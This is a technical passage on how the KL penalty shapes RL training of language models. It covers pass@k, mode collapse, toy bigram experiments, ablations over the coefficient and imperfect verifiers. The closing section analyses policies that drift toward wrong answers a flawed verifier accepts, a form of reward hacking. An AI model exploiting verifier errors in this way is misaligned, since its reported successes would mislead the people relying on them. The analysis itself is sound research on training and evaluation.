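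With many attempts, a model may also guess a right final answer by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models could solve. The starting model had at least one valid line of reasoning on 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model on 23 of 25. The same crossover appeared in the programming results, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

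The starting model also solved nearly all the AIME 2024 problems that the trained model solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes existing solutions more likely but doesn't produce new reasoning. The exact optimum also only reweights responses that the reference model can already give. But at β = 0.04, it would almost always solve a problem that the reference model solves with probability 10⁻⁶ per attempt and would almost certainly miss in 256 attempts. In a test of this kind, the exact optimum would therefore appear to solve many new problems.

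Benchmark problems are usually not in the training set, so the single-prompt formula doesn't directly apply to them. Yue and colleagues also trained models on 2,000 mathematics problems without a KL term. As training went on, pass@1 on the training set rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. On 821 test problems, the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the starting model's pass@256 for all six algorithms they tried.

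Adding a KL term with β = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but greatly lowered pass@128. The exact optimum gives up almost no success at that coefficient, so the sacrifice formula cannot explain the drop. Sampling from the trained model at a higher temperature, which makes its choices more random, did not close the gap to the starting model.

The guarantee about pass@k concerns plain sampling. Yue and colleagues instead sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and kept only the likeliest tokens at each step, up to a total probability of 95%. This changes both models' distributions, which weakens the comparison with the formula. But Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) found the same thing in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, where they sampled at a temperature of 1 with a cut-off of 99%. Their task was to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step, and at k = 16 the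 starting model overtook the one trained with GRPO.

Some trained models stay ahead of their starting models. In *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), three trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters stayed clearly ahead up to k = 16 attempts, while the lead of a 1.5-billion-parameter model narrowed. Yue and colleagues usually saw the crossover at tens or hundreds of attempts, so 16 may be too few to show it. The MaxRL runs by Tajwar and colleagues are stronger counter-evidence because most stayed above the starting model at large k.

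### What a limited network still guarantees

The formula for q_β assumes that the policy can be any distribution at all. Suppose instead that training finds π̂, the best policy that a given network can represent, and let π′ be any other policy that it can represent. Write q̂ and q′ for their success probabilities. Since J(π̂) is at least J(π′),

q′ − q̂ ≤ β·[ KL(π′‖π_ref) − KL(π̂‖π_ref) ] ≤ β·KL(π′‖π_ref).

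The success lost relative to any reachable policy is therefore at most β times that policy's divergence from the reference model. The bound also holds for averages over prompts, even when all prompts share the same model weights. It is linear in β, whereas the success lost by the exact optimum shrinks exponentially in 1/β.

The difference matters most when every successful policy the network can reach is far from the reference model. Suppose the network can succeed reliably only by always writing one particular 1,000-token solution, and the reference model gives that solution an average log-probability of −0.25 per token. That policy has a divergence of 250 nats, while the conditioned reference has a divergence of ln(1/p), or 4.6 nats for p = 0.01.

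| | Divergence, nats | β = 0.001 | β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible loss relative to the fixed solution | 250 | 0.25 | 10 (no limit) |
| Largest possible loss relative to the conditioned reference | 4.6 | 0.0046 | 0.184 |
| Actual sacrifice of the exact optimum | | 5 × 10⁻⁴³³ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

A bound of 10 is uninformative, because a success probability cannot fall by more than 1. In an extreme case, the network can represent only the reference model and the policy that repeats the fixed solution. The fixed solution then has the higher objective only if 1 − 250β is greater than p, which for p = 0.01 requires β below 0.004. At β = 0.04 the best available policy is the reference model, which fails 99% of the time, while at β = 0.001 it is the fixed solution, which always succeeds. Real networks can represent far more policies, but the example shows how a coefficient that is harmless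 in the formula could still block learning.

If π′ is the reference model, the bound shows that the average success probability of π̂ is at least the reference model's. There is no such guarantee for pass@k. The following small example, which is not from the papers, shows why.

Suppose method A solves 80% of the prompts and method B solves the other 20%. The reference model picks each method half the time. The network cannot distinguish the two kinds of prompt, so it must use A with the same probability a on all of them. Its average success probability is 0.2 + 0.6a, and the objective is highest when the log-odds of a are 0.6/β.

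| | Probability of method A | Average pass@1 | Average pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.646 | 0.587 | 1.000 |
| Optimum, β = 0.2 | 0.953 | 0.772 | 0.908 |
| Optimum, β = 0.1 | 0.998 | 0.799 | 0.808 |
| Optimum, β = 0.04 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

Pass@1 rises and pass@16 falls, as in Yue and colleagues' results, even though this policy is the exact maximiser within its class. A smaller β makes the drop in pass@16 worse. A network that could distinguish the two kinds of prompt would solve both more than 99.99% of the time at β = 0.1.

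### Near-deterministic policies

Dymetman makes a related argument about a single prompt. When the network cannot represent the tilted reference, training has to choose among the policies that the network can represent. Each additional percentage point of success then offsets 0.01/β nats of divergence from the reference model. That is 0.25 nats at β = 0.04 and 10 nats at β = 0.001, so a small β favours the policies that succeed most often.

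The policies that succeed most often may then be ones that repeat a few answers. A language model can learn one answer by putting almost all the probability on a single next token at each position. To match the conditioned reference, it must instead reweight every possible next token by the reference model's chance of success after that token. Dymetman cites proofs that, for some simple verifiers, no standard language model can do this exactly. He predicts the resulting collapse qualitatively but does not prove it.

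He illustrates it with sequences of three tokens, each of them 0, 1 or 2. Of the 27 possible sequences, the nine whose first and last tokens match are right. The reference model chooses its third token based on the first two and is right about 35% of the time. The trained policy is a *bigram* model, in which each token depends only on the one before it. It cannot use the first token when choosing the third, so it cannot represent the reference model conditioned on being right.

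Dymetman computed the objective and its gradient exactly for each β and started training from the reference model's probabilities. The policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, began near 3.1 nats, compared with about 2.0 nats for the conditioned reference.

| 1/β | β | Entropy, nats | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
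| 5 | 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%), 020 (1.7%), 010 (0.5%) |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The success rate rose to nearly 1, but the policy's total variation distance from the conditioned reference ended near 0.67. Another bigram policy has a distance of only about 0.37. Eight randomly generated reference models showed a similar pattern. At β = 0.02, their policies succeeded 99.6% of the time on average, with a mean entropy of 0.23 nats.

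Part of this loss is unavoidable if a bigram policy is to succeed every time. The bigram policy that minimises KL(π_c‖π) keeps much more variety, but it succeeds only 39% of the time. The third token depends only on the second, so a policy that always succeeds must choose a second token that identifies the first. Each second token can then follow only one first token, which leaves at most three of the nine right sequences.

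A bigram policy that gives 000, 111 and 222 in the reference model's proportions has a higher objective at every positive β than one that always gives 000. Both always succeed, but the three-sequence policy has a divergence of about 1.7 nats and the single-sequence policy has a larger one. Gradient ascent still ended at a single sequence, so the last part of the collapse comes from the optimisation, not from the limits of the bigram model. This fits Dymetman's other experiment, where a model that could represent the conditioned reference also collapsed at small β.

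The policy doesn't recover because the gradient is small for rare sequences. In a model with one logit per sequence, each logit moves in proportion to its sequence's probability. Suppose β is 0.01 and a correct sequence has fallen to a probability of 0.001, with a log-ratio to the reference model 6 nats below the dominant sequence's. Over 8,000 steps at Dymetman's learning rate of 0.1, the KL term would raise its probability by only about 10%, to 0.0011.

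The experiment is a limited model of language model training. It has one prompt, 27 responses and exact gradients, and Dymetman chose a verifier that requires information the policy lacks. It shows how a policy can lose alternative right answers, but it doesn't explain a fall in pass@k, because success on the one prompt rises to nearly 1 and pass@k rises too. Explaining a fall requires several prompts and shared weights, as in the example with methods A and B.

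### Is the target itself too narrow?

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) argues that the optimal policy can lack diversity too. If two correct answers have the same reward, the optimal policy keeps the ratio between their reference probabilities. An answer that was a million times less likely than another stays that way, and lowering β doesn't change this. Such ratios are common with long responses, since a difference of 14 nats in log-probability is enough.

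Unequal rewards can narrow the target distribution much further, since at small β even a slightly higher reward overrides the reference model's proportions. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the objective causes collapse, whichever algorithm optimises it.

Their remedy is to change the reward. Take a right answer z that the reference model finds likely. Any other right answer y becomes as likely as z at the optimum if its reward is

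r(z) + β·log( π_ref(z)/π_ref(y) ).

In the five-response example at β = 0.25, z is y₂. The reward for y₁ rises by 0.197 and the reward for y₃ by 0.050. With these new rewards, the optimal policy gives each of the three right answers a probability of 0.329. The increases are tiny when β is small. At β = 0.001, even an answer 20 nats less likely than z gets an increase of only 0.02. GX-Chen and colleagues call the method Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA) and report that it improved both quality and diversity in language models and in models that design molecules.

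With a plain 0/1 reward, the optimum is exactly as diverse among right answers as the reference model, so "collapse" overstates its effect. This explains why rare right answers stay rare, but not the further loss of variety that d'Aliberti and colleagues measured, or why pass@k falls below its starting value.

### What the explanations predict

If the target alone determined the result, a well-trained model would keep the reference model's proportions among right answers at every β, and only a different reward or reference model would change them. If the network's limits caused the loss of diversity, the loss would persist under perfect optimisation, grow as β fell, and be milder in networks that can represent more distributions.

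A third explanation, from *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026), is that the ordinary gradient tends to favour right answers that are already likely during training. On this view, a KL term opposes this tendency without removing it, and collapse should grow with the length of training even in a network that can represent the optimum. To remove the tendency, they divide each reward by how often its outcome appears in the group. In a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, GRPO with an entropy bonus settled on one region, while their version covered all four.

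With a KL penalty in the objective, the tilted reference is the unique optimum and keeps every right answer. Sinha and colleagues' description of collapse under the ordinary objective as inevitable is therefore too strong when the penalty is included. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, also attribute the loss of diversity in reinforcement learning to optimisation, but they give an example where the penalty preserves diversity. In their toy problem, two separate groups of 25 actions, out of 100, earn a reward. GRPO kept both groups at every positive β they tried.

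The bigram experiment suggests that the limits of the network and the path of training can together reduce diversity. A larger β should help with either, so finding that it preserves diversity doesn't show which one caused the loss at a smaller β.

### Training toward the conditioned reference

Kruszewski and colleagues keep the conditioned reference π_c as the target but change how they measure distance from it. KL(π‖π_c) is infinite for any policy that ever fails, while KL(π_c‖π) stays finite but penalizes failures only weakly. Their method, α-DPG, uses the *α-divergences*, which approach KL(π_c‖π) as α approaches 0 and KL(π‖π_c) as α approaches 1. The penalty for failures is finite for every α below 1.

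Apart from a constant factor, each response receives the score

( π_c(y)/π(y) )^{1−α} − 1,

with an upper limit of 10 to keep training stable. A wrong response always scores −1, because π_c gives it probability zero. A right response scores more if the policy has neglected it. For the policy that gives y₃ 88% of the time in the five-response example, the scores are as follows.

| Response | π_c | π | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.999 |
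|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.20 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 1.83 | 1.00 | 0.001 |
| y₂ | 0.44 | 0.05 | 7.80 | 4.11 | 1.97 | 0.002 |
| y₃ | 0.36 | 0.88 | −0.59 | −0.49 | −0.36 | −0.001 |
| y₄, y₅ | 0 | 0.01 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

At α = 0.999, the right answers all get almost the same score, about 1 above the wrong ones, so training is close to ordinary policy gradient without a KL penalty. At α = 0.25, training strongly pushes up the probability of the neglected answers y₁ and y₂, but only when they are sampled, and an answer that the policy has almost stopped giving will seldom appear in a batch.

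The score also requires p, since π_c(y) is π_ref(y)/p for a right answer. Kruszewski and colleagues estimate p from the responses already sampled for training. They average π_ref(y)/π(y) over these responses, counting each wrong one as zero, and never let the estimate fall below 10⁻⁴.

They trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model for writing Lean proofs, on about 10,000 problems and tested it on 200 others. They called a problem easy if at least 80% of a model's attempts succeeded, and unsolved if none did. The table shows how many of the 200 test problems changed category after each kind of training.

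| Training | Became easy | Solved before, unsolved after | Unsolved before, solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | 81 | 24 | 3 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 34 | 3 | 4 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 68 | 16 | 6 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 26 | 3 | 7 |

GRPO without a penalty made the most problems easy, but it also stopped solving the most problems. On one problem, all 16 of its sampled proofs were identical. A penalty with β = 0.1 prevented most of these losses but more than halved the number of problems that became easy. With α = 0.25, α-DPG had the highest pass@256 of the methods Kruszewski and colleagues highlight and did better than the starting model at every k. Its advantage over GRPO with β = 0.1 is small in these counts, with seven newly solved problems compared with four. With α = 0.999, α-DPG generally did better than GRPO without a penalty.

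No setting was best at every k. Raising α improved pass@1 but tended to lower pass@256, so the method trades coverage against reliability. All of these models were still far from the conditioned reference, which would have a pass@1 and a pass@256 of 1 on every solvable prompt.

Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence comes from one task and one starting model. Other groups have reached similar conclusions about the divergence. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) attribute losses in pass@k to the usual KL penalty and propose other divergences instead. *Beyond Mode Collapse* describes a method that approximates KL(π_c‖π)-style training with a target built from each group of sampled responses.

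None of this shows whether a different divergence helps by changing the best policy the network can reach or by changing the path of training. As a test for future work, Kruszewski and colleagues suggest starting training with a low α and raising it gradually. If the final model kept more variety than one trained at the high α throughout, the path would matter. If both ended with the same coverage, the limits of the network would be the likelier cause.

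## What have training runs with different KL coefficients shown?

The most direct way to measure the penalty's effect is to train the same model with different values of β and nothing else changed. Most published comparisons of this kind are side checks in papers about something else. In some, β makes no visible difference, and in others a weaker penalty, or none, raises accuracy by about two percentage points. At the coefficients these papers report, the exact formula predicts no visible difference. But it also predicts almost perfect success on every prompt the reference model sometimes solves, whereas the trained models still fail about half of their test questions.

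### Comparisons with little or no difference

Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, tested four KL coefficients between 0 and 0.05. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images, with a variant of GRPO called VAPO (Vision-Anchored Policy Optimization). VAPO cuts off each response at 20 random points and, at each point, asks the model whether a statement about the image is true. A correct response earns up to 0.1 extra if the model judges these statements well, and using the right format earns a separate reward. Each run used 5,000 questions, with five responses per question. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

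| β | Geometry3k | MMStar | HallusionBench | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3 | 59.3 | 55.3 | 52.4 |
| 0.01 | 47.7 | 59.1 | 55.5 | 52.5 |
| 0.02 | 47.9 | 58.4 | 54.9 | 52.3 |
| 0.05 | 48.3 | 59.8 | 54.3 | 52.3 |

The average was 46.6 before training, so every run gained about six points, and the choice of β changed that by at most 0.2. The setup can detect larger effects, since raising the weight of the extra reward from 0 to 0.1 on the same 5,000 questions lifted the average from 49.0 to 52.5. Scores on individual benchmarks change by up to 1.4 points with β, but in different directions. Geometry3k scores rise with β, HallusionBench scores mostly fall, and MMStar scores are lowest at 0.02 and highest at 0.05. These changes can't be distinguished from chance because there is only one figure per setting.

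A plain 0/1 reward tests the formula more cleanly. In *Self-Aligned Reward*, Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 23,000 math problems for 500 steps, with eight responses per problem. They used Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, so the reward keeps its original scale. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 41.5% to 53.4% with β = 0.001 and to 54.0% without the KL penalty.

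If we treat the two models' answers as independent, the standard error of that 0.6-point gap from the choice of test questions alone is also about 0.6 points. Chance would therefore typically produce a gap about this large, even before we count variation between training runs. The largest single difference was 2.1 points, on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school problems with altered numbers. On old AIME problems, the model with the penalty was slightly ahead.

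Han and colleagues repeated the comparison with two rewards that also favour concise answers. The first adds a small bonus for responses shorter than the group's average. The second, their own method, adds a bonus when seeing the question makes the response much more predictable.

| Reward | Accuracy, β = 0.001 | Accuracy, β = 0 | Tokens, β = 0.001 | Tokens, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0/1 only | 53.4 | 54.0 | 763 | 779 |
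| With length bonus | 52.6 | 52.8 | 572 | 634 |
| With self-aligned bonus | 54.1 | 53.3 | 602 | 560 |

They suggest that correctness dominates training in the first two cases and the bonus dominates in the third, so removing the penalty strengthens the effect of whichever one dominates. This explanation is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. At β = 0.001, even a bonus with a weight of 0.05 can shift the exact optimum by 50 nats, so the penalty would barely restrain either bonus if training reached the optimum.

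### Comparisons in which a weaker penalty did better

*Group Pattern Selection Optimization* (Wang, Song et al., 2026) reports the clearest gains from removing the penalty. Its method, GPSO, gives the model several instructions for solving each problem, such as to solve it directly, check the work, or try several solutions, and then trains on the responses to the instruction with the highest success rate. The paper compares runs with and without a KL term for two models, tested on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

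| Model | Before training | GPSO with KL | GPSO without KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B | 43.2 | 43.9 | 46.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 43.2 | 45.2 | 47.1 |

On the smaller model, the penalty appears to remove most of the benefit of training. Wang and colleagues conclude that the penalty stops the policy from exploring enough. They do not state β, the estimator or the number of training steps, so nobody can compare the size of the lost benefit with a prediction.

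The measurements are also noisy. Each AIME has 30 problems, and each score averages four attempts per problem, or 120 attempts in total. On the 2024 AIME, the smaller model's scores correspond to 70 successes without the penalty and 65 with it. Over both models and both years, there were 227 successes out of 480 without the penalty and 216 with it. The difference is 2.3 percentage points, and random sampling of responses alone could give it a standard error of up to 3.2 points. Each model would need about 84 attempts per problem on a pair of AIMEs to guarantee a standard error below one point for the difference between two models.

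Other figures in the same table make this result less certain. On the 7-billion-parameter model, keeping the penalty but turning off selection of the best instruction raised the average from 45.2 to 46.5, although selection is a central part of the method. For the smaller model, the nine scores in three other rows are identical to those another table gives for the finished model under three different instructions, so at least one of the two tables is probably wrong. The scores with and without the penalty are not among the duplicates, and the training curves with the penalty stay below those without it. The result may therefore well be real, but its size is uncertain.

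Köksal and Alatan (2025) compared two positive coefficients in *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards*. They trained Qwen2-VL-2B to classify satellite images and answer questions about them, using GRPO with four responses per image and at least 1,000 steps. One run used β = 0.04, the default in their software, and the other used 0.001. They describe both runs as using 16 training examples, but their scores for 0.001 match those of an 8-example model in their main results. The table therefore also includes the 16-example model from the main results.

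| Training | Classification | Questions | Locating objects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.04 | 53.9 | 63.6 | 30.7 | 57.8 |
| β = 0.001, as compared in the paper | 56.3 | 65.8 | 31.4 | 57.2 |
| β = 0.001, 16 examples in the main results | 57.4 | 64.2 | 31.8 | 58.1 |

Whichever row is correct, the smaller coefficient does better on most measures, by up to 3.5 points. But the choice of training data matters far more in this setting. When Köksal and Alatan trained on a single example, classification accuracy ranged from 49.6% to 76.8% depending on which of three examples they used. They also tested every saved version of each model and reported the best one, which favours runs whose scores fluctuate.

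Partway through the run with β = 0.04, the responses also suddenly became very long and often nonsensical, and stayed that way for about 200 steps before returning to normal. A stronger KL penalty should make such an episode less likely, since the reference model does not produce such responses.

The k3 estimate is one possible cause, because it makes large corrections for rare tokens. When a sampled token is 10,000 times less probable than under the reference model, the correction is about 400 at β = 0.04 and 10 at β = 0.001, while the standardised reward of one response in a group of four is below 2. However, Shah and colleagues found that training with k3 in the loss was stable at coefficients of 0.05 and above, so the estimate alone may not explain the episode.

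### Reasons for dropping the penalty

Some teams, including DAPO's, remove the penalty on principle. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Dr. GRPO, argues that a rule-based verifier stays accurate however far the policy moves. Removing the penalty also saves the memory and computation needed to run the reference model.

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares β = 0.001 with β = 0 in multi-stage training. In the second stage, the penalty pulled the policy back toward the reference model until the divergence was close to zero, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME stopped improving, so the team set β to 0 for the models it released.

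This result conflicts with the formula more than the other results do. At β = 0.001, the exact optimum on a prompt with p = 0.01 almost always succeeds and has a divergence of 4.6 nats. The penalty should therefore remove only divergence that does not help the model succeed. If it also removes divergence that helps, the training signal for success must be much weaker in practice than the objective implies.

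### Reasons for keeping it

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) supports keeping the penalty in long runs. The team trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, and found that the penalty kept training stable and the model's choices varied. They argue that the case for removing the penalty applies mainly to base models, which have not yet learned to write out coherent reasoning, whereas their starting model already had.

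They also found that the KL term came to dominate the loss as training went on, so the policy hardly changed. To fix this, they periodically reset the reference model to a recent copy of the policy and restarted the optimiser's running averages at the same time. The trained model's pass@1 on mathematics was 14.7 percentage points above the starting model's, and it also did better on a range of tasks when given many attempts. This comparison covers the whole training recipe, including the length of the run and the variety of tasks, so it does not isolate the penalty's effect.

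By the formula, each reset of the reference model lets training add up to another 1/β to the log-odds of success. This matters when β is large and prompts are hard. With a coefficient of 0.001, however, the first round could add 1,000 before any reset, which is enough for any prompt on which training would ever sample a success. *DeepSeek-R1* used that coefficient and replaced its reference model every 400 steps. If resets help at such small values, it is by removing an obstacle in training that does not affect the exact optimum.

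*ProRL* produced the smaller model in Wang and colleagues' comparison. It improved during a long run with a penalty and resets, then improved more in a further run without a penalty. These findings are compatible because a penalty may prevent gradual damage over thousands of steps and still slow a shorter run.

The DeepSeek-V3.2 report (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) treats β as a setting to choose for each domain. It recommends a weak penalty, or none, for some domains, such as mathematics, and finds that others benefit from a stronger one. It also corrects the k3 estimate with the importance weight that GRPO leaves out. With a perfect verifier, the formula gives a reason to vary β between domains only if p, the reference model's success rate, differs between them. Verifier error rates also differ between domains, which could justify different coefficients.

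### Testing the explanations

The next table compares the exact formula's prediction with the prediction for the k3 estimate. The k3 columns use 1 − q = β·log(q/p), the earlier result for responses in which many tokens each carry a small risk of failure. The last column gives the total divergence at which the penalty on a response equals a reward of 1.

| β | Exact sacrifice, p = 0.5 | Exact sacrifice, p = 0.01 | With k3, p = 0.5 | With k3, p = 0.01 | Divergence equal to the reward, nats |
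|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 × 10⁻⁴³⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁴³³ | 0.0007 | 0.005 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁴² | 0.007 | 0.046 | 100 |
| 0.04 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.027 | 0.176 | 25 |
| 0.05 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.033 | 0.218 | 20 |

Standardised rewards would roughly halve the losses in the k3 columns. The satellite-image results then fit the k3 prediction fairly well, because a coefficient of 0.04 should lower success by one to nine points on such prompts, and the observed differences reached 3.5 points. But the same calculation predicts a loss at β = 0.05 for Tian and colleagues, who found almost none. Either their software used a different estimate, or training stopped before the penalty had much effect. At 0.001, the k3 estimate could explain a loss of about half a point on prompts with p = 0.01, but not the complete halt in the Skywork run.

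The table describes the end of training, and the penalty can also slow progress on the way there. The following calculation, which is not from the papers, uses natural policy gradient because its path has a simple formula. Without a penalty, the log-odds of success rise by t after training for time t. With a penalty, the pull back grows as the log-odds move, and the rise is

(1 − e^{−βt})/β.

For a prompt with p = 0.01, the success probabilities during training are as follows.

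| Training time t | No penalty | β = 0.001 | β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.600 | 0.597 | 0.484 |
| 8 | 0.968 | 0.967 | 0.905 |
| 15 | 0.99997 | 0.99997 | 0.9987 |

A run with β = 0.04 that stops at t = 5 is almost 12 points behind, even though its final optimum is nearly perfect. It would catch up with 12% more training. Comparisons that stop after a fixed number of steps can therefore show a sizeable loss that would soon disappear. At β = 0.001 the delay is negligible, so this slowdown cannot explain an effect there.

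It is also an unlikely explanation for the satellite-image results. Each batch of 128 used each of the 16 training examples eight times, and training lasted at least 1,000 steps. Both runs had enough time to learn their training examples, so a difference on the test images more probably reflects how well they generalized to new images, which the single-prompt formula does not cover. The two GPSO runs would have to continue until both curves were flat to show whether the penalty lowered the final accuracy or only delayed it.

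The remaining candidate is a divergence far above the minimum. The exact optimum for p = 0.01 needs at most 4.6 nats, but training also changes a real policy's wording, layout and length in ways that do not affect the reward. Suppose the average log-ratio to the reference model is 0.05 per token. Responses averaged 763 tokens in Han and colleagues' run with a 0/1 reward and β = 0.001, and at that length the divergence would be 38 nats. The penalty would then be 0.04 at β = 0.001, but 1.5 at β = 0.04, which is more than the reward for a correct answer. With a penalty that large, the linear bound for limited networks no longer guarantees anything about success.

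Testing this requires the total divergence per response, but training software often reports an average per token, and the same average can correspond to very different totals. At 0.02 nats per token, a response of 250 tokens has a total divergence of 5 nats, and one of 8,000 tokens has 160. With β = 0.01, the penalties are 0.05 and 1.6. The training curves in the four ablation papers can't be used for this test because they show rewards, accuracy or response length rather than divergence.

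The response lengths are consistent with this explanation. Tian and colleagues found no effect, and the example responses they plot are about 250 tokens long. Wang and colleagues found an effect of about two points and allowed responses of up to 16,384 tokens during training. But the studies also differ in model, task, reward and probably estimator, and the satellite-image model showed a difference of similar size even though its reasoning was brief. Varying β and response length separately on one model would be a much better test.

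### Effects on repeated attempts

All four ablations measure the accuracy of single responses. Han and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, so their results don't show how varied its other answers are. Wang and colleagues sampled four responses per problem but averaged their scores instead of counting the problems solved at least once.

Changing the KL coefficient can raise or lower coverage, the share of problems the model solves at least once, without changing accuracy. A penalty greatly lowered pass@128 in Yue and colleagues' experiment, but it protected coverage in the Lean experiment by Kruszewski and colleagues. The flat averages across β in Tian and colleagues' results could therefore mean that β had no effect, or that it raised or lowered pass@k in a way that a single attempt per question would not reveal.

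## What does the penalty do when the 0/1 reward is sometimes wrong?

Most of the runs compared so far used verifiers that mark answers reliably, but many verifiers make mistakes. A *false negative* rejects a correct response, perhaps because the answer is in an unexpected format. A *false positive* accepts a wrong one, such as a program that passes the tests but fails on other inputs. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis in which more than 38% of the responses that a rule-based checker rejected were correct. Language models used as verifiers often produce false positives instead. Some accept 35% to 67% of wrong answers that begin by promising to solve the problem step by step.

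Errors affect the objective only through each response's average reward. If the verifier accepts response y with probability a(y), the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(a(y)/β). The effect of errors depends on whether a(y) varies only with correctness or also with other features of y.

### Random errors

Suppose the verifier rejects a correct response with probability ν and accepts a wrong one with probability φ, whatever else the response contains, and decides afresh each time. For the moment, let p and q be the probabilities of a correct response. A correct response then has an average reward of 1−ν and a wrong one has φ, so the gap between them is 1−ν−φ instead of 1. The formula for two reward levels gives

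log( q/(1−q) ) = log( p/(1−p) ) + (1−ν−φ)/β.

This noise has the same effect as raising the coefficient from β to β/(1−ν−φ). With ν = 0.2 and φ = 0.1, a β of 0.1 acts like 0.143. On a prompt with p = 0.01, the optimal policy is correct 91.7% of the time instead of 99.55%. Lowering β to 0.07 brings it back to 99.55%.

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) cites a result by Rad and colleagues that noise changes how long training takes but not where it ends, as long as ν+φ is below 1. But with a fixed KL penalty, noise also changes where training ends. If ν+φ equals 1, the marks carry no information about correctness and the optimum is the reference model.

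GRPO partly offsets the noise by standardising rewards. In a very large group with the same error rates, this widens the average gap from 0.7 to between 1.4 and 2.3, depending on q. Even with these errors, the penalty is therefore weaker than it would be with a perfect verifier and plain 0/1 rewards. This calculation is not from the papers.

Cai and colleagues propose two corrections. The first replaces the reward r with (r−φ)/(1−ν−φ), which in the example is 1.29 for an accepted response and −0.14 for a rejected one. These values average 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones, so β regains its usual meaning. The team passes them to GRPO without standardising them, because standardising turns any two reward values into the same pair of scores and would cancel the correction. The second needs only ν and restores the direction of the reward gradient, but it leaves the gradient's size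 multiplied by 1−ν−φ, so the penalty is still too strong by the same factor.

In one test, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was trained with a verifier that accepted 20% of wrong answers. It rejected 5% or 45% of correct ones, depending on features such as format. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 20.3% before training, 17.6% after training on the noisy rewards, and 31.9% after training with the second correction. A larger effective coefficient can't explain the drop below the starting accuracy, because 1−ν−φ was positive for every format. The corrected run also skipped standardisation, which may account for part of its advantage.

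### Systematic errors

Many verifiers are programs that always give the same response the same mark, so each error belongs to a particular response. If the errors are fixed in this way for the prompt with p = 0.01, at the same error rates, 0.8% of the reference model's responses are correct and accepted, and 9.9% are wrong and accepted. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy's accuracy approaches only 7.5%, whereas it would approach 100% if errors were drawn afresh each time a response was marked. A real network avoids much of this loss if the errors follow no pattern, because it cannot easily learn which wrong answers the verifier accepts.

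Errors with a pattern are more dangerous. From here on, p and q are again the probabilities that the verifier accepts a response. Suppose the verifier accepts every correct response and also some wrong ones. If the reference model has probability 10⁻⁴ of giving a correct response and 10⁻³ of giving a wrong one that the verifier accepts, then p = 0.0011. Both groups earn a reward of 1, so the optimum multiplies their probabilities by the same factor.

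| β | Accepted | Correct | Accepted but wrong | Wrong share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.0011 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 91% |
| 1 | 0.0030 | 0.0003 | 0.0027 | 91% |
| 0.2 | 0.140 | 0.013 | 0.128 | 91% |
| 0.1 | 0.960 | 0.087 | 0.873 | 91% |
| 0.04 | 1.000 | 0.091 | 0.909 | 91% |

Li and colleagues state, as a known result, that on each prompt the share of accepted responses that are wrong is the same at the optimum as under the reference model, for every positive β. A larger β therefore makes accepted wrong answers rarer, but it reduces the probability of accepted correct answers by the same factor.

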